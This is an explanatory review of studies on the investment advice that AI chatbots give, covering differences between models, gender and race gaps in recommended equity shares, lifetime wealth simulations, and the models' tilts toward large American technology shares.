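Switching from GPT-5.5 to Gemini raises the reference client's chance by 33 percentage points. The largest ethnic gap, between White and Hispanic clients of Gemini, is 10 points, and Claude's gender gap is 6. If we assume that the client otherwise gets the 60% portfolio, each extra 10 points of chance adds 3 points to the average equity share. Switching models therefore raises that share by about 10 points, while Gemini's ethnic gap is equivalent to about 3 points and Claude's gender gap to just under 2.

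With the returns assumed earlier, a client's $200,000 would grow over 30 years to about $728,000 with 60% in shares and $1,026,000 with 90%, though the client with 90% would face larger losses in a crash.

The researchers chose this atypical client because he falls near a dividing line, which makes every difference look as large as possible. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed widely on him, but their most frequent recommendation was the same for 94% of the 1,000 profiles. Changing the model or the client's name would probably make no difference for a 28-year-old with a conservative attitude and a five-year horizon.

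Across the full set of profiles, Claude recommended the most in shares, although Gemini recommended more risk for the reference client. The average recommended equity share was about 58% for Claude, 53% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-5.5. Claude agreed with GPT-5.5 on 74% of profiles. Where the two differed, Claude recommended the riskier portfolio 253 times and the safer one three times. In most of these cases, GPT-5.5 recommended the 30% portfolio and Claude recommended the 60% one.

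The models also differed in how they adjusted risk for the investor's goal. GPT-5.5 and Gemini recommended less risk for education savings than for retirement savings with the same horizon, while Claude recommended more. A couple saving for a child's education might therefore get opposite advice depending on which chatbot they used, with no sign that another would differ. The effect of age also varied, with Gemini cutting risk most between 28 and 45 and Claude between 45 and 62.

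King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes an expanded version of Baeckström and Matkovskyy's comparison with private bankers, covering nine models. Most were more cautious than the bankers, but some newer ones recommended more risk, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the bankers' overall pattern. With the most cautious setup, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 in 20 years, against £230,700 with the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would remove nearly all of that advantage, reducing the human figure to about £190,300.

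Location seems to matter much less than the model. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, each in its own language. The models' explanations referred to local conditions, but their advice was nearly uniform across countries and varied by model.

Some of the disagreement may come from the models' different default attitudes to risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) told three older models to imagine being an individual investor and fill in a broker's risk questionnaire, 100 times each. The average risk tolerance scores were 24.7 for GPT-4o, 20.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.7 for Llama 3.1. All three adjusted strongly when the prompt gave the investor a risk attitude, so these defaults probably matter most for users who don't describe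 their own.

### Which facts models use and which they ignore

Advice can also fit some people poorly because a model gives too little weight to their finances. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) examined this with 1,000 invented clients who differed in many ways, including age, income, savings, debt, dependants, time horizon, investment experience and risk tolerance. GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 built a portfolio for each client from a list of 20 products, including share funds, bonds, savings accounts and cryptocurrency.

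The researchers then trained a simpler program to predict the recommendations from the client's details. For many of the predictions they used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that repeatedly split the clients into groups, for example by whether they are over 50. A detail that makes the predictions much more accurate gets a large share of the credit. For the amount in shares, risk tolerance received these shares:

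| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight in GPT-4o's share allocation, leaving little for any other detail. The researchers also published a concentration index, the sum of the squared weights, which was 0.780 for this allocation. Risk tolerance alone contributes 0.882², or 0.778, so no other detail, including age, income and time horizon, can have had a weight of more than about 6%. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more widely, with age and time horizon playing a larger part, but income still contributed little.

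The models did use other facts when they were relevant to a product. For all four models, whether the client had an education goal best predicted how much they put into tax-advantaged accounts, a category that includes college savings plans. GPT-5.4 based its cash recommendations more on the client's liquid assets (money that is easy to access) than on risk tolerance.

Web search did not reliably fix the problem. The models almost never searched unless the researchers required it. When they did search, the three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because they kept finding the same popular products.

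Relying heavily on risk tolerance can be reasonable. In Merton's formula, halving a person's risk aversion doubles the recommended equity share. Fieberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a test of 32 models and, according to Ross and Lo, considered it broadly appropriate. But life-cycle theory recommends very different equity shares at 30 and at 60, and an adviser who looked only at risk tolerance would give clients of both ages the same portfolio if they were equally tolerant of risk.

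The two experiments appear to conflict on time horizon, which was nearly as important as risk tolerance in the Bond University study but a minor factor for most of Ross and Lo's models. Differences between the prompts may explain this. Agliata and Hasso gave each client one goal and one sum to invest, next to a list of worst past losses, so a five-year horizon was hard to overlook. Ross and Lo described their clients in much more detail and had the models choose from 20 products. A fact may affect a model's advice more in a short prompt than in a long, detailed one, though the two teams also tested different models.

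### How ignoring facts can harm particular groups

Suitability depends on both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, meaning how much they could lose without serious trouble. Ross and Lo argue that the models focus mostly on willingness. Their invented clients had no gender or race, so the experiment can't show which groups get worse advice as a result, but this focus could disadvantage some groups in at least two ways.

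Groups with less money have less capacity to absorb losses. Suppose two people each have $20,000 to invest and call themselves aggressive investors. One also has six months' pay in a savings account, and the other has no other money. A model that goes by the word "aggressive" puts both into the same portfolio, which then halves in a crash. The first can wait for a recovery, but the second may lose a job in the same recession and have to sell at a loss to pay the rent. Any group with smaller reserves on average will contain more people in the second position. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that models failed to take account of what a household owns and owes even when the prompt stated it.

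Groups may also answer the risk question differently. The women at the German bank had lower recorded risk tolerance than the men, and a model that relies heavily on this answer will carry the full difference into its advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly seven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, respond to a risk question with four possible answers. Moving up one step raised the recommended equity share by 20 to 28 percentage points. If women answered a fifth of a step lower than men on average, they would be advised to hold about 5 points less in shares, even if the prompt never revealed their gender. That could be right if the answers reflect what people want, but it would be a poor result if some women answered cautiously because they felt less sure of the subject.

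The answers are not very reliable either. In an American survey that asked the same people twice, in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different answer the second time. Bakshi and colleagues built prompts from 800 of these households, keeping their finances as they were in 2007 and changing only the answer. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended equity share moved by 24 to 35 points, depending on the model. Sending the same prompt twice moved it by no more than about 4 points. Some people may really have changed their minds after the 2008 financial crisis, but the effect on advice was just as large in a separate sample that researchers questioned twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

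The advice moved by an average of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over, counting people who gave the same answer twice. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also reacted more strongly to those changes, partly because the models capped the amount in shares for older clients. The average was 17 points for the poorest third of households and 11 for the richest third. Much of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, income and education, and the rest could be due to chance. The sample excluded households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, which may be the most exposed to this instability.

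The most cautious risk rating could override the rest of an investor's profile. When Bakshi and colleagues gave 100 households a rating of 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares to any of them, whatever their age or wealth. A 30-year-old who picked 0 during a bad week would get the same advice on shares as a retired person who picked it after years of thought.

The researchers tried warning the models that answers to the risk question are unreliable. The warning steadied the advice of most models, but it also raised the average equity share for people who had refused all financial risk from 4% to 22%. Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test, the client gave an answer that differed from an earlier one, and the model asked about the change before giving advice. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the equity share was within 2 points of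 the original recommendation on average, compared with a 34-point change when the model didn't ask. When the client confirmed the change, the advice still followed it. Real clients would often reply less clearly than the scripted one, and a chatbot would first have to notice that it should ask.

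## Prompts written by real people and their effect over a lifetime

The experiments above used invented clients with tidy lists of facts. Real users decide what to mention, and two people with the same finances may ask about different things. Choukhmane and colleagues collected prompts from real people and simulated the effect of following the resulting advice for life. The advice would leave most people with more savings, and more money in broad share funds, than they have now. But the simulated savers had about 4% less wealth at 60 when the prompts came from women than when they came from men. The model's reaction to gender accounts for only part of that gap, and the size of that part is unknown.

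### How the simulation works

Each of the 1,000 US adults in the survey wrote three messages. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to divide savings between shares and safer options. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed a check for AI-written answers and 15 whose messages didn't address the questions, leaving 952.

They then created 1,000 simulated people, who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Their pay rises, job losses and investment returns follow patterns in US data. Every year, each of them goes through five steps:

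1. The program picks, at random, the messages of a survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status.
2. It replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's own.
3. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
4. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds and cash, broad share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as cryptocurrency and gold.
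5. The program adds a year of pay, job changes and investment returns, and the person starts the next year with the new balances.

The 26-year-old whom GPT-5.2 told to open an account named "FUN" was one of these simulated people. A 25-year-old respondent who earned about $75,000 and had about $80,000 saved wrote the questions. The researchers changed those figures to match the simulated person but left the questions as the respondent wrote them. At 27, the same simulated person would send questions from a different respondent.

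GPT-5 Mini needs fixed rules for step 4 because the advice is often vague. For example, if GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund of six months' expenses, new savings go into cash until the balance reaches six months of after-tax income. The same rules apply to everyone, so they are unlikely to create a gender gap, though they could affect its size. When the researchers skipped this step and asked GPT-5.2 directly for dollar amounts, its general pattern of advice barely changed.

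### Most people would save more and own more shares

The respondents' average equity share was around 30%, and a third of them owned no stocks. In every age group, more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth.

The researchers applied GPT-5.2's advice to each respondent's actual finances for a single year. The proportion who owned equities rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average equity share rose by about 5 points. The changes were much larger when simulated people followed the advice every year. Nearly all owned equities, and their equity shares were up to 40 points higher than those of respondents of the same age. Virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Most of their risky investments were in broad funds, which theory favours over individual stocks or cryptocurrency.

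*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) quotes Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, as saying that AI "seems to be nudging people in the right direction". The one-year result is a better guide than the lifetime result to what a single conversation might achieve. The lifetime result compares simulated savers who always follow the advice with real people, who may have had medical bills or divorces that the simulation leaves out.

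GPT-5.2 also adapted its advice to people's concerns in sensible ways. It recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 points less in shares when a prompt mentioned inflation or a possible recession, and saving about 10 points less when a prompt mentioned financial hardship.

The advice was weaker on when to spend. After a job loss, simulated people cut their spending by about half, even when they had plenty of savings. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, a slower pace than the researchers' life-cycle model would advise.

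GPT-5.2 may even have recommended too much saving. Life-cycle models use a number, the discount factor, to describe how much people value next year's spending compared with this year's. It is normally a little below 1, because most people would rather have something now than later. To reproduce GPT-5.2's advice, the researchers needed a factor of 1.034, which describes someone who prefers to wait. They suggest that the advice might set a high target because people tend to fall short. When they replaced the respondents' messages with a detailed prompt they wrote themselves, which gave all the relevant finances and mentioned life-cycle planning, the factor fell to a more realistic 0.99 and spending fell less after a job loss.

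### Less wealth from some people's prompts

To compare groups, the researchers reran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time, such as women and then men. The simulated people had the same pay, job losses and investment returns in both runs. The gaps between groups therefore come only from what each group wrote and how GPT-5.2 responded, not from lower pay or career breaks.

| Whose prompts | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Total saved | Average equity share |
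|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) less | About the same | 2.94 points lower |
| People with lower financial literacy | People with higher financial literacy | $46,000 (4.1%) less | Slightly more | 1.64 points lower |
| People new to AI financial advice | People who had used it | $100,000 (5.7%) less | 4.3% less | Within half a point |

#### Women and men

Most of the gender gap comes from the lower allocation to shares, which appeared at all ages and income levels. In the simulation, shares return an average of 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe assets. Holding 2.94 percentage points less of a portfolio in shares therefore lowers the annual return before tax by 0.0294 × 6.4, or about 0.19 percentage points. Over a career, this grows to a few per cent of wealth. If shares beat safe assets by only 4 points a year, as in the earlier examples, this part of the gap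 would be more than a third smaller.

The women gave GPT-5.2 about as much information as the men did. Their three messages totaled 98 words on average, compared with 95 for the men, and about 45% of each group mentioned a dollar amount. But the two groups wrote about different things. According to Blumberg, women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", while men more often used "portfolio", "strategy" and "crypto".

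#### Financial literacy and experience with AI

The "lower financial literacy" group includes everyone who got at least one of five quiz questions wrong, and 345 of its 598 members got four right. Their prompts led GPT-5.2 to recommend slightly more saving but also a lower equity share, which outweighed the extra saving.

The people "new to AI" had not used it for financial advice in the past three months, though some may have used it for other things. Their prompts led to less saving. One of them asked for a budget on a new wage of $20 an hour and asked where to invest "starting with $50". A respondent who had used AI for financial advice had $5,000 to invest and told the chatbot to act as a professional investment analyst with more than 20 years of experience.

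The $100,000 gap does not show that the newcomers received worse advice. People who save less have more to spend in the meantime, and GPT-5.2 usually advised more saving than is easy to justify with the life-cycle model. The gender gap is different because women's prompts led to about as much saving as men's but a lower return. Even so, a portfolio with fewer shares also loses less in a crash, a benefit that average wealth does not measure.

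#### How certain the gaps are

The dollar estimates have wide margins of error, which Choukhmane and colleagues reported in a March 2026 version of the paper. The gender gap could plausibly be from zero to about $121,000, the literacy gap from zero to $97,000, and the gap for AI experience from $44,000 to $156,000.

The percentages are more reliable than the dollar averages, which a few very rich simulated people can change a lot. The percentages come from the logarithm of wealth, so a 4% difference counts the same whether a person has $200,000 or $5 million. For gender, the plausible range is about 1% to 7%.

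Some parts of the simulation also relied on prompts from only a few real people. Among older workers with middle incomes, for instance, 16 women and 48 men had written prompts. An unusual prompt from one of those women could have influenced the advice in many simulated years.

### Separating the author from the label

Women's prompts could lead to lower equity shares in two ways. Women may write about different things from men, and the resulting change in advice is called the author effect, or the demand side in economists' terms. GPT-5.2 may also give different advice when it is told that the user is a woman, which is called the label effect, or the supply side.

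To separate them, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 789 sets of messages (83%) that didn't reveal the writer's gender, leaving out any that mentioned being a mother or a wife, for example. Each time the simulation used one of these sets, the program added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the beginning, chosen at random. About half of the women's prompts and half of the men's therefore gave the wrong gender.

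The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates several effects at once. In words, their equation is:

change in equity share = (author effect × woman author) + (label effect × woman label) + group average + chance

"Woman author" is 1 if a woman wrote the prompt and 0 if a man did. "Woman label" is 1 if the prompt says "I am a woman" and 0 if it says "I am a man". The group average is the average change for simulated people of similar age, income and employment status, so the equation compares prompts that similar people sent. The author effect and label effect are the values that best fit the results, which cover roughly 40,000 simulated years of working life.

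The equity share here includes only broad stock funds. The researchers measured how much it changed in one year because GPT-5.2 usually advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing investments alone.

They estimated an author effect of −0.96 percentage points and a label effect of −0.54. Suppose that a simulated person has 60% in share funds, and that a man's prompt with a man's label would raise this to 62% over the year. The equation predicts the following results for the other combinations:

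| | "I am a man" | "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man wrote the prompt | 62.00% | 61.46% |
| A woman wrote the prompt | 61.04% | 60.50% |

The author effect accounts for about two-thirds of the full 1.50-point difference, and the label effect for about one-third. Given the margins of error, the label effect could account for anything from about a fifth to a half.

The equation also assumes that the label has the same effect in every prompt. If "I am a woman" changed GPT-5.2's answers only when the prompt also mentioned children, the estimate would average a larger effect on some women with no effect on others.

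#### What the author effect includes

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the label effect is causal, but they couldn't randomly assign who wrote each prompt. The author effect therefore combines the effects of every difference between men's and women's messages, including the circumstances they describe. The researchers replaced each respondent's age, income and savings with the simulated person's, but generally left in the debts, children and health problems mentioned in the prompt. Women in the survey mentioned debt more often than men, and telling someone in debt to put less into shares may be good advice.

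The author effect could also include some unequal treatment. GPT-4 advised nurses and web developers differently, and GPT-5.2 might similarly associate a message about groceries and family with women and recommend fewer shares. Adding "I am a man" might not fully cancel that association.

Researchers could narrow this down by giving men and women the same invented finances and asking them to write their own prompts. Any remaining author effect would come from how people ask, because their circumstances would be identical.

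#### Other investments and saving

Women's prompts also led to slightly less money in individual shares, cryptocurrency and other undiversified assets. The author effect was −0.19 points and the label effect was almost exactly zero. In theory there is no reason to hold these assets, so the difference probably didn't harm women.

The results for saving are much less clear. The "woman" label lowered the recommended saving rate by an estimated 1.76 percentage points of income, but the margin of error was about 3 points in either direction, so the true effect could be zero or a reduction of nearly 5 points. Simulated workers saved an average of 17% of their income, so a true reduction of 1.76 points would mean saving about a tenth less. That would cost a woman more than the label's effect on her equity share, so it is worth testing with more data.

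### Race labels had almost no effect

The researchers repeated the experiment with the labels "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White", after leaving out prompts that mentioned race. They did not have enough data to study other groups and had not asked whether respondents were Hispanic.

| Comparison | Author effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 (±0.29) | −0.54 (±0.29) |
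| Black and White people | +0.66 (±0.41) | +0.03 (±0.35) |
| Asian and White people | −0.65 (±0.51) | −0.16 (±0.35) |

*Difference in the one-year change in the percentage held in broad share funds, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. A negative number means less in shares for women, Black people or Asian people.*

Prompts by Black respondents led to a slightly higher equity share than prompts by White respondents, and prompts by Asian respondents led to a slightly lower one. The labels themselves made no detectable difference. For Black users, the margin of error is small enough to rule out a reduction as large as the one for women, and for Asian users it is only just small enough.

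The author effects for race are based on few people, since about 11% of the survey respondents were Black and 6% were Asian. Another sample of Asian respondents might well have produced a noticeably different result.

Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may train models more strictly to ignore race than to ignore gender. They also caution that such training would target statements such as "I am Black". GPT-5.2 might still respond to a name, a dialect or some other detail that suggests the user's race. This concern is realistic because different cues to the same race often pushed the answers in opposite directions in tests by Tonneau and colleagues.

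### Why the $60,000 is not the cost of prejudice

The gender gap in wealth has attracted the most press attention. The simulation does not support the claim in the headline of IBTimes UK's *More Women Are Turning to AI for Financial Advice* (2026) that women's prompts "may be costing them $60,000". It also does not support the conclusion that a prejudiced chatbot is costing them that amount.

The $60,000 comes from all the differences between men's and women's prompts, together with GPT-5.2's responses to them. Some of those differences are in wording, but others are in facts about people's lives, such as having debts or children. In 83% of cases, the prompt did not include the user's gender. GPT-5.2 could have guessed it from other details, but nobody has measured how much of the $60,000 comes from such guesses.

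Another common mistake is to divide the $60,000 using the results of the label experiment. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, attributes about two-thirds of the gap in "wealth outcomes" to the prompts and the rest to the label, which would put the label's share at about $20,000. The March version of the paper made a similar claim about retirement wealth, but the researchers dropped it from the July version and now say explicitly that the experiment does not break down the lifetime gap.

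The $60,000 in the lifetime simulation builds up over 38 years, while the label experiment measures changes in a single year. The simulation used all the prompts as people wrote them. The label experiment excluded prompts that revealed gender and added to the rest a statement that their writers had chosen not to include.

The label's lifetime cost could be well above or below $20,000. If the label kept a woman's equity share a constant 0.54 percentage points lower, her wealth at 60 would be less than 1% lower. But the gap in equity share could grow if she stated her gender every year, because she might put less of each year's savings into shares and GPT-5.2's advice rarely included rebalancing existing investments.

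The researchers could measure this directly by running the lifetime simulation twice with the same prompts, adding "I am a man" to every message in one run and "I am a woman" in the other. They haven't reported such a test, and without one, no one can say how many dollars the label costs over a lifetime.

Researchers also disagree about whether every label effect is unfair, although each one is unequal treatment whatever the reason for it. Choukhmane told Vereckey that some differences in advice may be appropriate because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. A longer life is a good reason to save more, but not an obvious reason to hold fewer shares.

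### Whether people would follow the advice

The simulation's most important assumption is that people follow GPT-5.2's advice exactly, every year. Choukhmane and colleagues stress that their results describe the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it.

In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of a US wealth-management platform that had an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, and could link their questions to their later trades. After investors started using the assistant, the share of their new purchases that went into index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points.

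Gupta, who supervised Baldinger's research, adds in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some of them might have made the same purchase anyway. A change to the assistant's instructions in December 2025 provides better evidence. After the change, the assistant recommended specific investments more often, and funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points. The share fell by the same amount after the platform reversed the change in January.

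People evidently follow some of the advice, but far from all of it. These investors may follow it more than most people would, because they had already linked their accounts to an investment service and the assistant could refer to their actual holdings. If everyone followed only part of the advice, both the benefits and the gaps between groups would probably shrink. If women and men followed it to different extents, the gender gap could grow or shrink.

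Other assumptions also affect the results. The simulated people ask one question a year and never reply, so GPT-5.2 cannot get missing facts through follow-up questions. It has no record of earlier years, unlike a chatbot that saves details about its users. Each simulated person sends a different respondent's prompt every year, which averages out individual habits. Someone who always asks about safe savings accounts could therefore end up much further behind than the average gap suggests.

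The simulation also omits mortgages and workplace retirement accounts, and it uses the same model for an entire lifetime, although nobody will take advice from GPT-5.2 for 38 years. The dollar figures are therefore best used to compare the effects of different prompts, not to forecast what users will lose.

### Which results hold for other models

The researchers repeated the main simulation with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model of similar age, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. GPT-5 Mini still converted the answers into dollar amounts. Following either model's advice would also lead people to own more shares and build larger savings buffers. Their advice had the same weaknesses as GPT-5.2's, including a tendency towards round numbers, sharp cuts in spending after a job loss and little rebalancing.

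These checks cover the average advice people receive. Choukhmane and colleagues report no equivalent checks for the wealth gaps by gender, financial literacy or AI experience, or for the experiments with gender and race labels, so those results apply only to GPT-5.2. As a partial exception, they noted in the March version that the gender gap in equity shares was larger among prompts that stated the writer's gender, and that Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. The larger gap could be a reaction to gender, but people who mention being a mother or a husband may also write about different financial needs.

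Other models probably show a gender label effect in the same direction as GPT-5.2's, since Foltyn and Olsson found an average gap of 1.8 points across 33 models. Their figure is larger than 0.54, but the two aren't directly comparable. Advice on a whole portfolio can change all of it at once, while advice about one year's savings changes only a small part of what most people own.

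## Experiments on which investments the models favour

When researchers ask models to name investments, the answers lean heavily towards large American companies, especially in technology. Every user is exposed to this tilt, but its effect on ordinary savers is less clear. Most of the experiments below asked for individual shares or a list of products, while people who just ask what to do with their savings mostly hear about broad funds.

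### Why a tilt needs a benchmark

Suppose 30% of the shares a model recommends are in technology companies. Whether that is too much depends on what it is compared with. Analysts usually sort companies into 11 sectors, so an equal split would give technology about 9%. If technology companies account for 25% of the value of all the world's listed shares, the model favours technology by 5 percentage points. If they account for 32% of the American market, the model recommends slightly less technology than an American index fund holds.

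Economists often use the world market portfolio as a benchmark. It holds every listed company in proportion to its total value. Investors' buying and selling sets prices, so these proportions reflect investors' collective expectations. A company that most investors expect to grow already has a high price and a large weight in the portfolio. Holding more than that weight is a bet that other investors underestimate the company.

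People can reasonably depart from this benchmark. An American who will retire on dollars has some reason to hold extra American shares, for example.

### American shares and technology

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) compared chatbots' portfolios with a Vanguard fund that tracks share markets worldwide. They asked ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Gemini and Copilot how to invest $10,000. Each prompt gave the investor one of three ages and one of three attitudes to risk. They sent each of the nine combinations to each chatbot ten times, which produced 270 answers, and then broke the recommended funds down into the companies each held.

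| Measure | Chatbots' portfolios | World share fund |
|---|---|---|
| American shares, as a percentage of all shares | Over 93% | 59% |
| Money in the three shares that investors had traded most in the past three months | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Money in single shares and actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% |

The chatbots also put more than the world fund into technology and into the sector that includes car makers and online shops. The funds they recommended charged higher fees.

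In the second row, ChatGPT probably named famous companies, whose shares always trade heavily. Winder and colleagues call this "trend chasing", but the version they tested had no web access and had finished its training well before the test, so it couldn't have known what investors had traded in the past three months.

The researchers later collected a total of 90 answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models showed the same tilts, and their recommendations were even more concentrated in a few sectors. Those models are now about two years old, and the experiment would be easy to repeat on current ones.

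#### What a better prompt can fix

Winder and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to ChatGPT's prompt. "I don't want to pay any management fees" made little difference, and 48% of the money still went to single shares and active funds. Asking ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification and active management, sharply reduced stock-picking and brought the proportion of most-traded shares down to about the benchmark level. The proportion of American shares fell only to about 80%, still far above the benchmark's 59%.

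Asking for socially responsible investments reduced the portfolio's tilt towards American investments. But ChatGPT also recommended more individual shares and active funds, which raised fees, and concentrated the portfolio in utilities. The companies' average rating on social and environmental measures did not significantly improve.

The American tilt may do little harm in a typical year. If American and foreign shares each have annual swings (standard deviation) of 18%, with a correlation of 0.8, a portfolio with 93% in American shares has swings of 17.8%, compared with 17.1% for one with 59%. The greater danger is a long slump in one country. Japan's main share index peaked in 1989 and did not pass that level again until 2024.

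#### Home bias, and users outside the United States

Investors in many countries hold more domestic shares than those shares' weight in the world market would suggest, which economists call home bias. Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) found it in an early test of GPT-4, reported in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*. For a 30-year-old American with a high tolerance for risk, GPT-4 put 78% of the money allocated to shares in American companies. An automated service from a professional advisory firm put 50% there, and American companies made up about 60% of the world market.

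A test with an American client can't distinguish home bias from a preference for American shares whatever the user's country. Fieberg and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that they also saw home bias for a German client, which suggests that GPT-4 responded to the client's country. Winder and colleagues did not state a country, so their 93% looks more like a default towards the United States, though prompts in English about dollars may have signalled to the chatbots that the user was American.

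Later evidence about users elsewhere is indirect. The SAFE working paper described earlier found nearly uniform advice across 21 countries, but that advice could still include too many American shares for everyone. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) tested how 22 models judged financial claims that might be misinformation. Setting a claim in the United States mostly made the judgments more positive, while setting it in mainland China or elsewhere in Asia made them more negative. The judgments of larger and more advanced models shifted less.

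By contrast, *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues in which models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms. The proposed explanation is a gap in the training data, perhaps because less of the bad news about those firms appears in English. Judging a claim and forecasting a company's results are different tasks, and neither shows which investments a model would recommend to a saver in Shanghai.

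A direct test would send a model the same question from users in, say, Germany, Japan and Brazil, in their own languages, and record the percentages it recommends putting in domestic and American stocks. Home bias would push the domestic percentage above that country's share of the world market, while a general tilt towards American stocks would raise the American percentage for all users.

### A few famous products

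In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour individual products. They wrote 16,200 prompts that combined details such as budget, time horizon and risk tolerance, and sent each one five times to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Most prompts asked for one type of product (shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies or savings accounts).

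When asked for shares, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of all the money into Apple. Microsoft made up 23.3% of GPT-4o's share recommendations. GPT-4o named about 3.5 companies per answer, so Microsoft appeared in roughly 83% of its answers. Microsoft was among the top three shares by amount invested for every model, and Apple was among the top two for all except Llama 3.1.

The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if every product receives the same amount and approaches 1 if one product receives everything. With *n* products in order from the least to the most recommended, and *x*ᵢ as the amount for product *i*, the formula is:

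Gini = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ ÷ (*n* × Σ*x*ᵢ)

The average across models and product types was about 0.94. This sounds extreme, but the index has no allowance for the size of each company. Imagine a market of four companies, one worth $70 billion and three worth $10 billion each. A model that recommended them in exactly those proportions would have no tilt relative to the market, yet its Gini index would be:

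(−3×10 − 1×10 + 1×10 + 3×70) ÷ (4×100) = 0.45

In a real market with thousands of small companies and a few giants, a neutral index fund would score much higher still. A model would score 0 only if it gave the strange advice to invest as much in a tiny company as in Apple.

The amounts for individual companies are better evidence. The share that Qwen-Plus recommended investing in Apple was more than four times Apple's share of the S&P 500, even though that index contains only large American companies. Apple made up roughly 7% of the index's value when Zhi and colleagues published their results.

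Zhi and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompts, including an instruction to be fair, and these lowered the Gini index by only 0.02 on average. Even a large drop would not have shown that the advice had improved, because the model might only have spread the money over more individual shares.

The prompts asked for a product of a given type and told the models to reply with only names or codes, so a model asked for shares couldn't reply that an index fund would be safer. A separate test let the models divide money among all four types of product. Qwen-Plus, which had the largest tilt to Apple, put 65% into mutual funds, and GPT-4o put the most into savings.

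### Whether models stick to a first view

A model could name Microsoft often because the company is famous, without judging it a better investment. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated fame from preference by choosing the companies for the models to judge, 427 that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent equal numbers of reasons to buy and sell each one. Each reason included a predicted price change of 5%. Six other models read both sides and had to answer "buy" or "sell", ten times per company, with the reasons in a different order each time.

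The evidence was balanced, so any consistent answer had to come from something else, such as what a model had learned about the company. The researchers scored each company as follows:

preference score = |number of buys − number of sells| ÷ 10

They report higher average scores for larger companies in most models:

| Model | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 |
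| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies, but their formula takes an absolute value, so ten sells count the same as ten buys. The scores therefore show that DeepSeek-V3 gave more consistent answers about large companies, but not whether it mostly recommended buying or selling them. Counting the buys separately would show this. A model that chose between buy and sell at random would also average about 0.25 rather than 0, and GPT-4.1 scored not far above that.

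The models did not all favour the same sector. Technology had the highest score in DeepSeek-V3, utilities in Qwen3, and energy in Llama 4 Scout, Gemini and GPT-4.1. This makes it less likely that all models rate technology shares as better investments, though they may still name them more often.

In another test, the models chose between a "momentum" argument (buy what has been rising) and a "contrarian" one (buy what has been falling). All six chose the contrarian argument more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four. This is evidence against trend chasing as an explanation for the portfolios in *Biased echoes*, but it is consistent with the idea that those chatbots simply named well-known companies.

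#### Adding evidence against the first view

Lee and colleagues then gave the models more reasons against their first answer than for it, such as three against and two in favour. The models almost always changed their answer when all the evidence opposed it, but did so much less often when some evidence supported it. The models with the highest preference scores changed their answers least often. Even when the opposing evidence predicted price changes of up to 15%, against 5% for the supporting evidence, most models reversed fewer than 60% of their answers.

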